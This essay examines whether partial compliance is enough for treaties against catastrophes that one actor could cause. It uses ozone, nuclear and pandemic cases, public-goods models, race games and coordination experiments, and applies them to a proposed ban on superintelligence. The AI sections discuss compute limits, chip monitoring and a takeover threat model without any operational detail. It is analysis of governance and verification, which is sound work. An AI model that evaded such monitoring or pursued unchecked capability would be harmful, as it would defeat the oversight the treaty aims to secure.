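# Treaties against threats that a single actor could cause: whether partial compliance is enough

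## What is partial compliance, and when can one actor cause a catastrophe?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to limit weapons, pollution, the ivory trade and much else, but hardly any treaty works perfectly. Some states never join, some join and cheat, and some join in good faith but cannot make their own citizens obey. Partial compliance means any such shortfall from full restraint. Many treaties are still useful despite partial compliance, but whether a particular treaty can be depends largely on how the harm it is meant to prevent comes about.

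Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, production of CFCs for uses such as insulating foam was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. Emissions of CFC-11, one of these ozone-destroying gases, nevertheless rose between 2012 and 2017, probably because somebody was making it illegally. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, eastern China accounted for around 60% of the increase. BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories* reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had identified eight companies in four Chinese provinces that used the gas in foam.

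Each of those companies added a little to a shared total. In the model simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, the extra emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year. Ten years of the production that caused them would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years, with wide uncertainty, while much larger emissions that continued indefinitely would delay it by well over a decade. The damage depends on the amount of cheating, and a small amount does little harm. Scientists cannot tell whether all of the unexpected emissions have stopped, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), but the ozone over Antarctica is recovering anyway.

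Suppose a virus that spreads easily and kills a large share of the people it infects escapes from one laboratory. The resulting pandemic would be just as severe even if every other laboratory in the world had followed every rule.

The laboratory is an example of a single-actor threat, a catastrophe that one state, firm or group could cause whatever everyone else does. The actor needs the means but not the intention, so an accident counts. This definition simplifies slightly, since other people can develop vaccines or close borders once the virus is out, but they cannot prevent the disaster by keeping the rules themselves. Real threats often fall somewhere between the foam factory and the laboratory, and economists have formal models of how separate actions combine into one outcome.

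### Three gaps in a treaty

People who complain that a treaty leaks may mean quite different problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, looked back on ten years of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It listed nuclear black markets, states that cheated and states that left in a single sentence, though the remedies for these have little in common.

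A state that never joins a treaty cannot violate it, because international law binds states only with their own consent. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) calls this the most basic principle of international law. Inspectors therefore have no right to enter a non-party's territory. Other states can still make membership more attractive, penalize staying out, or restrict the non-party's access to the necessary equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty against superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) that combines all three. It would offer states that join security and access to AI infrastructure, use economic sanctions where offers fail, and aim export controls mainly at states that stay out.

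A state that cheats on a treaty is clearly breaking an obligation it accepted, but it hides what it does, so the violation is hard to prove. Other parties need evidence early enough to act on it. They also need evidence when nobody is cheating, because suspicion can cause much of the same damage. Scher and colleagues, for example, expect China to assume that the United States is concealing computer chips, and the United States to assume the same of China.

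A government that intends to comply with a treaty can still fail if compliance depends on private actors. Only states test nuclear weapons, so a government that signed the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere could keep it by deciding to. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change what power stations and motorists do, which means writing regulations, hiring people who understand them, and catching offenders. Chayes and Chayes point out that rich countries fail at this too. After the Gulf War, international inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and the ability to control such exports were presumably at their highest.

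Sanctions accomplish little against a government that wants to comply but cannot. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the members had fully met their duty to report their CFC consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures and needed technical help. Domestic criminal law can also help. Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must make it a crime at home to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, so the ban applies to individuals as well as governments (Dunworth, 2019, *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*).

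These gaps are hard to separate in practice. China belongs to the Montreal Protocol, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether its officials failed to find the foam makers or preferred not to look. A party that withdraws becomes a non-party but keeps the knowledge and equipment it acquired as a member.

A treaty against a single-actor threat could fail without any state breaking it. By the usual legal standard, a state may count as compliant once it has passed the laws and set up the agencies that the treaty requires, so every government could be compliant on the day the virus escapes from the laboratory. The treaty's rules can also be too weak. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to quotas that were so high that the whale population crashed.

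### What participation, verification and enforcement do

Participation means how many of the relevant states have joined. A raw count of members can mislead. Dunworth observes that the vast majority of states pose no risk to the treaties on weapons of mass destruction and have never held the weapons in question. Some joined the NPT for reputation, trade or technical cooperation. Membership by states that pose no risk is welcome but removes little danger. For a single-actor threat, the important number is how many states with the means to cause the catastrophe remain outside the treaty.

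Verification is the gathering of evidence on whether the rules are being kept, through means such as declarations, inspections, satellites and informants. It doesn't physically stop anyone from cheating, but it reassures honest parties that they are not being deceived and gives a would-be cheat reason to expect discovery. How well it works depends partly on what the rule requires. From 1954, governments tried to stop tankers from dumping oily ballast water by limiting how much oil a ship could discharge on a voyage. The results were poor for over twenty years because nobody could measure what a captain did at sea. In 1978, governments instead required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, and Chayes and Chayes report that compliance came close to 100 percent.

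No comparably simple check exists for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys a range of methods, none of them comprehensive on its own, but holds that several together could make an effective system and warns against rejecting a good system because it is imperfect. That advice is sensible for most treaties, but for a threat that a single actor could cause, it leaves open how large a breach the combined methods could miss.

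Enforcement covers whatever other states do to bring a violator back into line. Dunworth describes a spectrum that starts with technical and legal assistance and runs through public shaming and the suspension of privileges to sanctions. She also notes a basic difference from domestic law, which is that no supreme body stands above states with authority to punish them. Enforcement against a state therefore happens when other states decide to bear its costs. (Scholars disagree about whether violators mostly need help or punishment.)

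### The "acceptable" level of compliance

Abram and Antonia Chayes, who give the best-known general answer to how much cheating a treaty can stand, are relaxed about it. They argue that nobody can measure whether states in general keep their promises. No statistics support the claim that almost all nations obey almost all of international law almost all of the time, or the opposite claim that states break their word whenever it suits them. The Chayeses assume that states tend to comply, since they find that assumption more useful for improving treaties. In their view, only some breaches are calculated, and many come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the years it takes to change an industry.

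They conclude from this that a regime, meaning a treaty and the institutions and habits around it, should have to reach only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, given the interests the treaty exists to protect, rather than strict compliance. They compare this to the speed limit. Average traffic on American interstate highways runs perhaps ten miles an hour over it, the police mostly leave such drivers alone, and the practical task is to keep speeding within bounds.

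The acceptable level of compliance changes. An economist would spend more on enforcement until an extra dollar bought only a dollar's worth of compliance, but nobody has the numbers to calculate that point, so the choice is political. Sometimes the parties to a treaty suddenly start to demand near-total compliance. The parties to the convention on trade in endangered species had long tolerated lapses, but they banned the commercial ivory trade after the number of elephants in East Africa fell alarmingly in the 1980s. Japan had a legal right to exempt itself, but gave up the exemption under heavy pressure from the United States and several European countries. Chayes and Chayes think that a Japanese exemption would have left little of the regime. They suspect that treaties have something like a critical mass, so that enough defections, or one flagrant violation by a major power, could make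 a treaty collapse.

What about treaties in which states can tolerate very few violations? Here Chayes and Chayes expect the standard to tighten with the cost of relying on somebody else's promise. Security treaties ought then to demand strict compliance, and they find that experience bears this out "to some extent". American pressure in the 1970s ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel. North Korea, under heavy pressure of its own, had accepted inspections shortly before they wrote. (It later left the NPT and tested a bomb.)

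Yet they also find unexpected tolerance of a deliberate and serious breach. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border. The two governments argued about it for years before the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to eliminate the radar, but the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty. American leaders accepted some "nonperformance at the margin" in exchange for holding back any Soviet move that would have shifted the strategic balance.

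This tolerance made sense because the badly placed radar did no harm by itself. It might have helped a future missile defence, but there was time to argue about it. When the breach itself is the catastrophe, as with the escaped virus, the same test, based on the interests the treaty protects, requires strictness about the forbidden act but still allows leniency about late paperwork. The Chayes argument therefore does not justify partial compliance in general.

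Two parts of the argument apply poorly to threats that a single actor could cause, though. First, the idea of a critical mass concerns whether the regime survives, but a single breach could kill millions of people even if every other party complied. Second, governments find the acceptable level of compliance largely by trial and error. They took more than two decades to find a rule that worked for oil pollution from tankers, and the sea could absorb their mistakes in the meantime.

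### The AI terms

Asking the same question about AI requires only a few technical ideas. Superintelligence, as defined above, is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour a long halt to its development, instead define it for legal purposes as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

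Developers train a modern AI model by running a computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. It is useful to treaty drafters because they can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The draft treaty would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training for some models available in 2025 had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP.

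The operations run on AI chips, which are expensive, specialised processors. Frontier developers need thousands of them, so inspectors have something physical to look for. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s (a leading Nvidia chip; sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required falls to a third each year. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After three more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about a month.

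Scher and colleagues hold that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If they are right, which many people dispute, the threat is much more like the laboratory than the foam factory. All three gaps in a treaty would then be dangerous, and their draft addresses each of them: states outside the agreement, secret state-backed projects inside it, and companies, since a party must not permit any entity in its jurisdiction to exceed the limits. They also set the limits well short of superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. A party could then break the compute limit without causing a catastrophe, and the others might have time to respond. But nobody knows how wide that margin is, and algorithmic progress narrows it. This leaves open what level of compliance is acceptable when one violation could be fatal.

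## How does the risk change when some actors comply and others do not?

The formal models of how separate actions combine come from the economics of public goods, which are benefits that reach everybody, including people who contributed nothing. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other possibilities. If xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what the whole community ends up with, the three rules are:

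- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Minimum, or "weakest link": X = the smallest xᵢ
- Maximum, or "best shot": X = the largest xᵢ

Suppose three countries contribute 10, 6 and 1. The sum is 17, the minimum is 1 and the maximum is 10. If the third country stops contributing, the sum falls only to 16 and the maximum stays at 10, but the minimum falls to 0.

Hirshleifer illustrated the minimum rule with a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds part of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest part, so extra height elsewhere adds no protection. Defence against asteroids follows the maximum rule, because one country's working system protects everyone.

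Many problems fall between the sum and the minimum. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. The result is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Intermediate weights describe a problem in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

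These rules concern benefits, and for harms the minimum and maximum change places. For example, the world is only as safe as its least careful virus laboratory, which has the lowest score if we rate laboratories by care and the highest if we rate them by danger. A single-actor threat is therefore a weakest-link problem for the people trying to prevent it. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a conflict with this structure, in which the defenders do only as well as their weakest member and the attackers do as well as their best.

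### Where ozone, smallpox and nuclear weapons fall

The economist Scott Barrett turned these rules into a classification of global public goods. His book *Why cooperate?* has a chapter each on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, which correspond to Hirshleifer's maximum, minimum and sum. He adds "mutual restraint", where states must agree on what not to do, and "coordination", where they only need to do the same thing, such as measure time by a common standard.

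A table from the book, reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), lists protection of the ozone layer as an aggregate effort. Small shortfalls are tolerable in aggregate efforts. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, gives the example of Monaco and Montenegro, whose greenhouse gas emissions are too small to affect the climate much.

Disease eradication is a weakest-link good. As long as smallpox circulated in one country, travellers could carry it back to countries that had eliminated it.

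Nuclear weapons fall mainly under mutual restraint, which in the table includes non-use, non-proliferation and bans on nuclear testing. The table also puts bans on biotechnology research in this class. Mutual restraint needs no financing, because refraining costs no money directly, but it is difficult to enforce. Securing nuclear materials is a weakest-link good, since a thief needs only one badly guarded store.

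Knowing that a treaty requires mutual restraint isn't enough to tell how much damage one violation would cause. A nuclear test in the atmosphere adds to the fallout from other tests, so it follows the sum rule, in which total harm is the sum of each actor's contribution. A nuclear attack on a city is a catastrophe whatever other states do. A treaty drafter therefore has to consider the harm from each forbidden act separately.

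The class also presupposes that people agree on what counts as harm. Anomaly objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good when he applies it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, since many people would see those technologies as benefits. A state that thinks the forbidden thing is good has its own reason to stay out of any treaty based on restraint.

### A model with twenty actors

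The three rules treat each actor's effect as certain, but a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses may go for decades without an accident. Suppose that each of n actors has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a given actor causes no catastrophe that year is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

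If twenty actors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If eighteen of them join a treaty and stop completely, the other two still produce a risk of about 2% a year. Compliance by nine-tenths of the actors therefore removes roughly nine-tenths of the yearly risk. The harm from an actual catastrophe follows the maximum rule, but the actors' chances of causing one nearly add up as long as they are small, so each actor that stops lowers the total risk.

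But the two actors outside the treaty continue. Two actors take as many chances in ten years as twenty actors take in one, so the risk over the decade is again 18%.

The result is worse if the outsiders are the reckless ones. It seems likely that they would be, since an actor that worries little about the danger has little reason to join. Suppose that these two have a 5% chance each, and the other eighteen 1%. (All these percentages are only illustrative.)

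| Actors that continue | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty at 1% | 18% | 87% |
| Two at 1% | 2% | 18% |
| Eighteen at 1% and two at 5% | 25% | 94% |
| Two at 5% | 10% | 64% |

In the reckless case, a treaty with 90% participation removes only about three-fifths of the yearly risk, and a catastrophe within the decade is still more likely than not.

Partial compliance therefore lowers the yearly risk and gives people more time, but it does not make them safe. If twenty actors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that one has happened reaches one half after about three and a half years. With only the two actors outside the treaty, that takes about thirty-four years. The extra three decades are very valuable if people use them to develop a vaccine, say, or to persuade the two outsiders to join. If nothing else changes, a catastrophe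 is still likely, but later. To keep the risk over ten years below 1%, each outsider's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be about 0.05%, one-twentieth of what the model assumes.

### How far the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that accidents are independent. Suppose instead that all twenty laboratories use the same air filter, which has a hidden defect, so that either all of them leak in a given year or none does. The yearly risk is then 1% whether there are twenty laboratories or two, so the treaty does not reduce it. At the other extreme, if no two accidents fall in the same year, the risk drops from 20% to 2%. This is close to the result for independent accidents, where it drops from 18% to 2%. Shared causes of failure would make the risk without a treaty smaller than the formula predicts, but they would also make partial compliance less useful.

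The model also holds p constant over time. If the two outsiders each start at 1% but p rises by one percentage point a year, perhaps because they take on more ambitious work, the risk over ten years is about 68% instead of 18%. If they learn from near misses and p halves every year, the total risk never exceeds about 4%, however long they continue. Whether an incomplete treaty can last safely therefore depends heavily on how the outsiders' yearly risk changes.

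Finally, the outsiders may behave differently once the others stop. They could hire the scientists who have lost their jobs or take over the abandoned market. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies Hirshleifer's three rules to AI and warns of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules. If six of the eighteen complying actors moved abroad and continued, eight would remain active and the yearly risk would be nearly 8%, even though none of the eight would be in the territory the treaty covers.

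Blomquist and colleagues also think that states may hesitate to spend on safety if they fear their rivals will spend the same resources on offensive capabilities. These are arguments about incentives, not measurements of what outsiders do. The effect could even be the opposite, since an outsider that was hurrying only to keep up might slow down when the others stopped. In the model, the two outsiders would have to become almost ten times as dangerous to cancel the treaty's benefit in the first year. But even if each outsider's yearly chance only doubled to 2%, the risk over ten years would be about 33%.

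### The unilateralist's curse

An actor may also cause a disaster through a deliberate act that it sincerely believes will help everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this becomes more likely as more actors can act alone. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

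In their model, each actor wants to proceed only if the true value of the project, V*, is positive. Nobody knows V*, so each actor estimates it with a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose that V* is −1, so the project is a bad idea, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N actors makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as before, with p now equal to about 0.16. That is about 50% with four actors and about 97% with twenty.

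None of these actors is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, but its highest estimate becomes more extreme. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting. Many others could have done the same and had not, but one release was enough to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

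Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks actors in this position to become less willing to act alone. They could pool their information, hold a majority vote, or each demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. With five actors and the numbers above, the chance that the bad project goes ahead is about 58% if everyone acts on their own judgement and about 3% if all five obey a majority vote. If four hold a vote that needs three in favour and the fifth acts on its own judgement, the chance is about 17%. Partial compliance again removes most of the risk, and nearly all of what remains comes from the fifth actor.

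The same problem arises in reverse when any one actor can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that cannot take effect until every signatory ratifies it. Such a rule lets the most pessimistic state stop the whole treaty, though drafters who are afraid of outsiders might be tempted to adopt it.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to the principle themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the same objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action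 so strongly that a little more of it did good. The historical record is also a poor guide to catastrophes that nobody could recover from, because it includes only mistakes that someone survived to record. The objection is strong for leaks and unpopular ideas but much weaker for releasing a virus.

### The free driver

With the unilateralist's curse, actors disagree because some of them are mistaken, but actors may also disagree because they want different things. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, examines this second kind of disagreement in solar geoengineering, the cooling method from the twenty-country example. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to free-ride on the efforts of others, and the world does too little. Reflective particles are cheap, so the danger is that the world does too much.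 Weitzman quotes a rough estimate of eight billion dollars a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford alone.

In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred level of cooling, and cooling costs nothing. Countries that want less cooling can't easily undo what another country has done. The country that wants the most, which Weitzman calls the dominant free driver, therefore adds particles until it reaches its preferred level, and that becomes the level for every country.

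Suppose five countries of equal population want 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5 units of cooling. The world gets 5. If the first four sign a treaty that limits cooling to 1 unit, the world still gets 5, because the fifth country supplies whatever is missing. Participation of 80% therefore changes nothing, whereas in the model with twenty laboratories every actor that stopped reduced the risk a little. If instead the country that wants 5 joins and the one that wants 2 stays out, the world gets 2.

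Weitzman's remedy is a vote. He assumes that too much cooling does three times as much harm, per unit, as too little. Raising the level would then need the support of three-quarters of the world's voters, and a quarter would be enough to lower it. In the five-country example this settles on 1 unit. Weitzman proves that such a rule minimizes the total loss if everyone's losses follow the same simple pattern, an assumption for which he admits he has no strong foundation. He also asks whether the proposal is naive, and answers "Almost surely yes." The vote works only if the losers obey it, and the country that wants 5 units gives up the most by obeying. (Whether states would choose to comply with such a treaty is a separate question.)

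Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, accept that one powerful state could technically act alone as a free driver. But the cooling lasts only if somebody keeps injecting particles for decades, and they think a solitary programme is unlikely to survive politically for that long. Three of the four authors work for Stardust Labs, a company with an interest in the technology, though they call its deployment premature. Their argument is reasonable for geoengineering, because other states would have years to bargain with the free driver or put pressure on it. It does not apply to an escaped virus, which keeps spreading without further effort from the laboratory that released it.

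## Why would a state comply if one defector could undo the treaty?

Weitzman's vote on cooling works only if the losing states obey it, and no higher authority can force them to. A self-interested state will keep a treaty only if it does better by keeping it than by breaking it, which depends on what the other states do. Game theory is the study of such choices, and two of its standard models lead to very different conclusions about promises of restraint.

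Suppose two states can each build a new weapon. In the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by building it whatever the other does, because the weapon protects it if the rival builds and gives it an advantage if the rival doesn't. Both therefore build, although both would have preferred that neither did. Signing a treaty doesn't by itself change either state's reasons to build.

In the assurance game, a state prefers to build the weapon if its rival builds one and to refrain if its rival refrains. It is stable for both to build or for both to refrain, since neither state gains by changing course alone. A treaty can work without punishment in this game because it only has to convince each state that the other will hold back. Barrett (2016) considers the international system very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, and suggests that negotiators rely on coordination.

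### Barrett's treaty game

Barrett's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each of N countries can cut its pollution. Cutting costs a country 1 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b. No country gains by cutting alone, because b is less than 1, but every country gains if they all cut, because bN is more than 1.

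The treaty game has three stages. Countries first decide whether to join. The parties then choose together whether to cut, and finally each outsider chooses for itself. Solving the game means starting from the last stage and working backwards.

Suppose there are ten countries, and each cut costs the country that makes it 1 and gives every country 0.3. Outsiders never cut, because 0.3 is less than 1. The parties cut only if there are at least four of them, since three cuts would give each party only 0.9. A country that expects exactly three others to join will therefore join, because the treaty then takes effect and the country gains 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, instead of nothing. A country that expects four others to join stays out and gains 1.2 without cutting. Exactly four countries join, and the total gain is 8, compared with 20 if all ten had cut.

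The four members stay because the benefit would end if one left. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this as a carrot and a stick, because members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, even though doing less also hurts them. When the benefit, b, is lower, the treaty is larger but less valuable. At b = 0.15, it would take seven members, and their cuts would yield a total gain of only 3.5.

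A treaty can tolerate six outsiders when the harm adds up across countries. Six outsiders could make a treaty against a single-actor threat nearly worthless, but the incentives also change when one country's failure ruins the result for all. Barrett illustrates this with smallpox. Suppose a country scores 5 if it lets the disease persist at home, 3 if it pays to eliminate the disease while others do not, and 7 if every country eliminates it. (The numbers are made up, but the order is Barrett's.) A country that expects all the others to succeed will eliminate the disease too, because it would score 5 instead of 7 if it tried to free-ride. But if it expects even one other country to fail, it prefers 5 to 3 and lets the disease persist.

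One defector's power to undo a treaty can itself be a reason to comply, provided the defector shares in the loss and gains nothing by defecting. Letting smallpox persist gave a country no advantage over its neighbours, but developing a dangerous technology might.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states can each race for such a technology or refrain. If neither races, both score 0. A state scores 10 for winning, −50 for losing to a rival, and −100 if there is a catastrophe. Each racer independently causes a catastrophe with probability q. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. These values are illustrative, and the thresholds below depend on them.

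Against a restrained rival, a racer gains 10 with probability 1 − q and loses 100 with probability q. Its average result is 10 − 110q, which is better than 0 only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%.

If its rival races, a state that refrains loses 50 if the rival succeeds and 100 if the rival causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability q. Its average result is −50 − 50q. If the state races too, both avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − q)², and its average result is then −20, halfway between winning and losing. Otherwise it loses 100, so its overall average is 80(1 − q)² − 100. Racing is therefore the better choice if q is below 3/8, or 37.5%.

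| Average result for one state | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4.5 | −12 | −45 |
| Only its rival races | −52.5 | −60 | −75 |
| Both race | −27.8 | −48.8 | −80 |

At 5% the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up at −27.8 when they could have had 0 by refraining. At 20% it is an assurance game, in which each state refrains only if it trusts the other enough to do the same. At 50% a state refrains even if its rival races, because joining the race would mostly add to the danger.

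The more dangerous both states believe the technology to be, the less they need to trust each other. With q at 20%, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees at least a 48% chance that its rival will refrain. That threshold rises to about 95% with q at 10% and falls to about 15% with q at 30%.

The example also bears on Barrett's (1998) claim that the main difficulty in international cooperation is deterring free riders, not enforcing compliance. Models of treaties often assume that parties keep their word, and *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* defends this assumption by citing the custom in international law that treaties bind those who sign them. The assumption is fairly reasonable when a state that dislikes the rules can openly stay out and lose little by it.

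But suppose both states put q at 5%. If a state openly refuses to join, it can expect its rival to race as well, and its payoff is −27.8. If it joins and complies, it gets 0. If it joins and then races in secret while its rival complies, it gets 4.5. The fear of starting a race is therefore enough to make both states join, but it doesn't stop them from cheating. Barrett's claim fails for a technology that a party could develop in secret, unless the others can detect the cheating in time.

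### Would defection be suicidal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this problem might not apply to a ban on superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a government would have no incentive to rush ahead if it understood the danger, because it would be killing itself along with everyone else. They think people who predict defection are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to try at those odds, but they think the real odds are far worse because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

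The race example supports the conditional part of this argument, and it shows that leaders would refrain even if they thought death was far from certain. Leaders who put q above 37.5% would refrain whatever their rivals did, and those who put it above 9% would refrain if they trusted their rivals enough. The example is also consistent with the concession, because at 5% both states race.

But leaders may disagree about q. If one government puts it at 50% and the other at 5%, the second races and the first refrains, leaving the first with an even chance of catastrophe by its own estimate. If the first government puts q at 20% instead, it races too. Even when two governments agree that q is 20%, both will race if each thinks the other is probably a sceptic. Restraint therefore requires leaders to understand the danger and to be fairly confident that the other leaders do too.

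Some leaders may regard defeat by a rival as almost as bad as extinction. If losing cost 90 instead of 50, a state would race against a racing rival at any q below about 83%. It would still refrain against a restrained rival once q passed 9%, but at a q of 20% the trust it needs in order to refrain would rise from 48% to about 72%.

Yudkowsky and Soares would back up understanding with monitoring and strict enforcement, including military force if a state is determined to press ahead. They expect that even a leader who disagreed would not want to take on a coalition of great powers. The numbers give this some support, because deterring a lone sceptic takes a much smaller penalty than stopping a race between two states. At 5%, an expected penalty of more than 4.5 would deter a state from racing alone, but the penalty would have to exceed 24.7 if its rival were already racing.

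Their comparison with North Korea is weaker. They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. But they argue that merely building a superintelligence would be fatal, so the comparison helps only if leaders come to see building one as they now see launching a nuclear attack.

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues the opposite, that AI development is a dilemma in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. He cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. The case shows how fast rivals can escalate, but a drone does not threaten to wipe out the country that builds it. In the terms of the example,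 q was close to zero, and everyone expects a race when q is that low.

Dasdan's argument about repeated dealings is stronger. Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats faces retaliation later. He notes that this requires patient players who can observe each other's actions in a game that has no end. A race for a decisive technology ends when somebody wins or a catastrophe happens, and after that retaliation may be impossible.

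### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested some of these predictions on volunteers who play for small amounts of money. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) compared the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. In theory, free riding should be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, where everyone can leave the work to one contributor. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved one after another, but players who chose simultaneously made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

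Group size matters a great deal. In a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, each player chose a number from 1 to 7, and earnings depended on the player's own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when everyone else chose 7, so the only reason to choose less was doubt that the others would choose 7.

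*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reports that 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome, while in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Larger groups require more confidence in each player. If the only choices are 7 and 1, a player should choose 7 if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will. That means being 50% sure of one person in a pair, but about 95% sure of each of the other fourteen people in a group of fifteen.

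Weber found that growing a group gradually was a partial remedy. He started with two players and added others until there were twelve, letting the newcomers see how the group had played so far. Several of these groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group did so if it started with twelve players or if its newcomers couldn't see the earlier play. This gives some support to starting a treaty with a few states and admitting others once it has a record, though a small treaty doesn't constrain dangerous outsiders in the meantime.

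### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The players in Van Huyck's game knew exactly what each choice would cost them. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people know that a catastrophe is possible but not how much effort will prevent it. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15 on average. The students made non-binding pledges before they contributed.

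Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and eighteen of them reached it. For the other twenty, a computerized wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. Sixteen of those groups gave so little that they were certain to fail, and the remaining four had at least an 80% chance of failing.

The incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150 and 149 chips in the pot, one more chip saves its buyer €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The direct payment of €0.05 brings the buyer's gain to €0.20, but the chip may cost €1. The whole group would gain €2 from the same chip, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the size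 of the loss did not have this effect.

The two groups that missed a known threshold each had one student who contributed far less than he or she had pledged.

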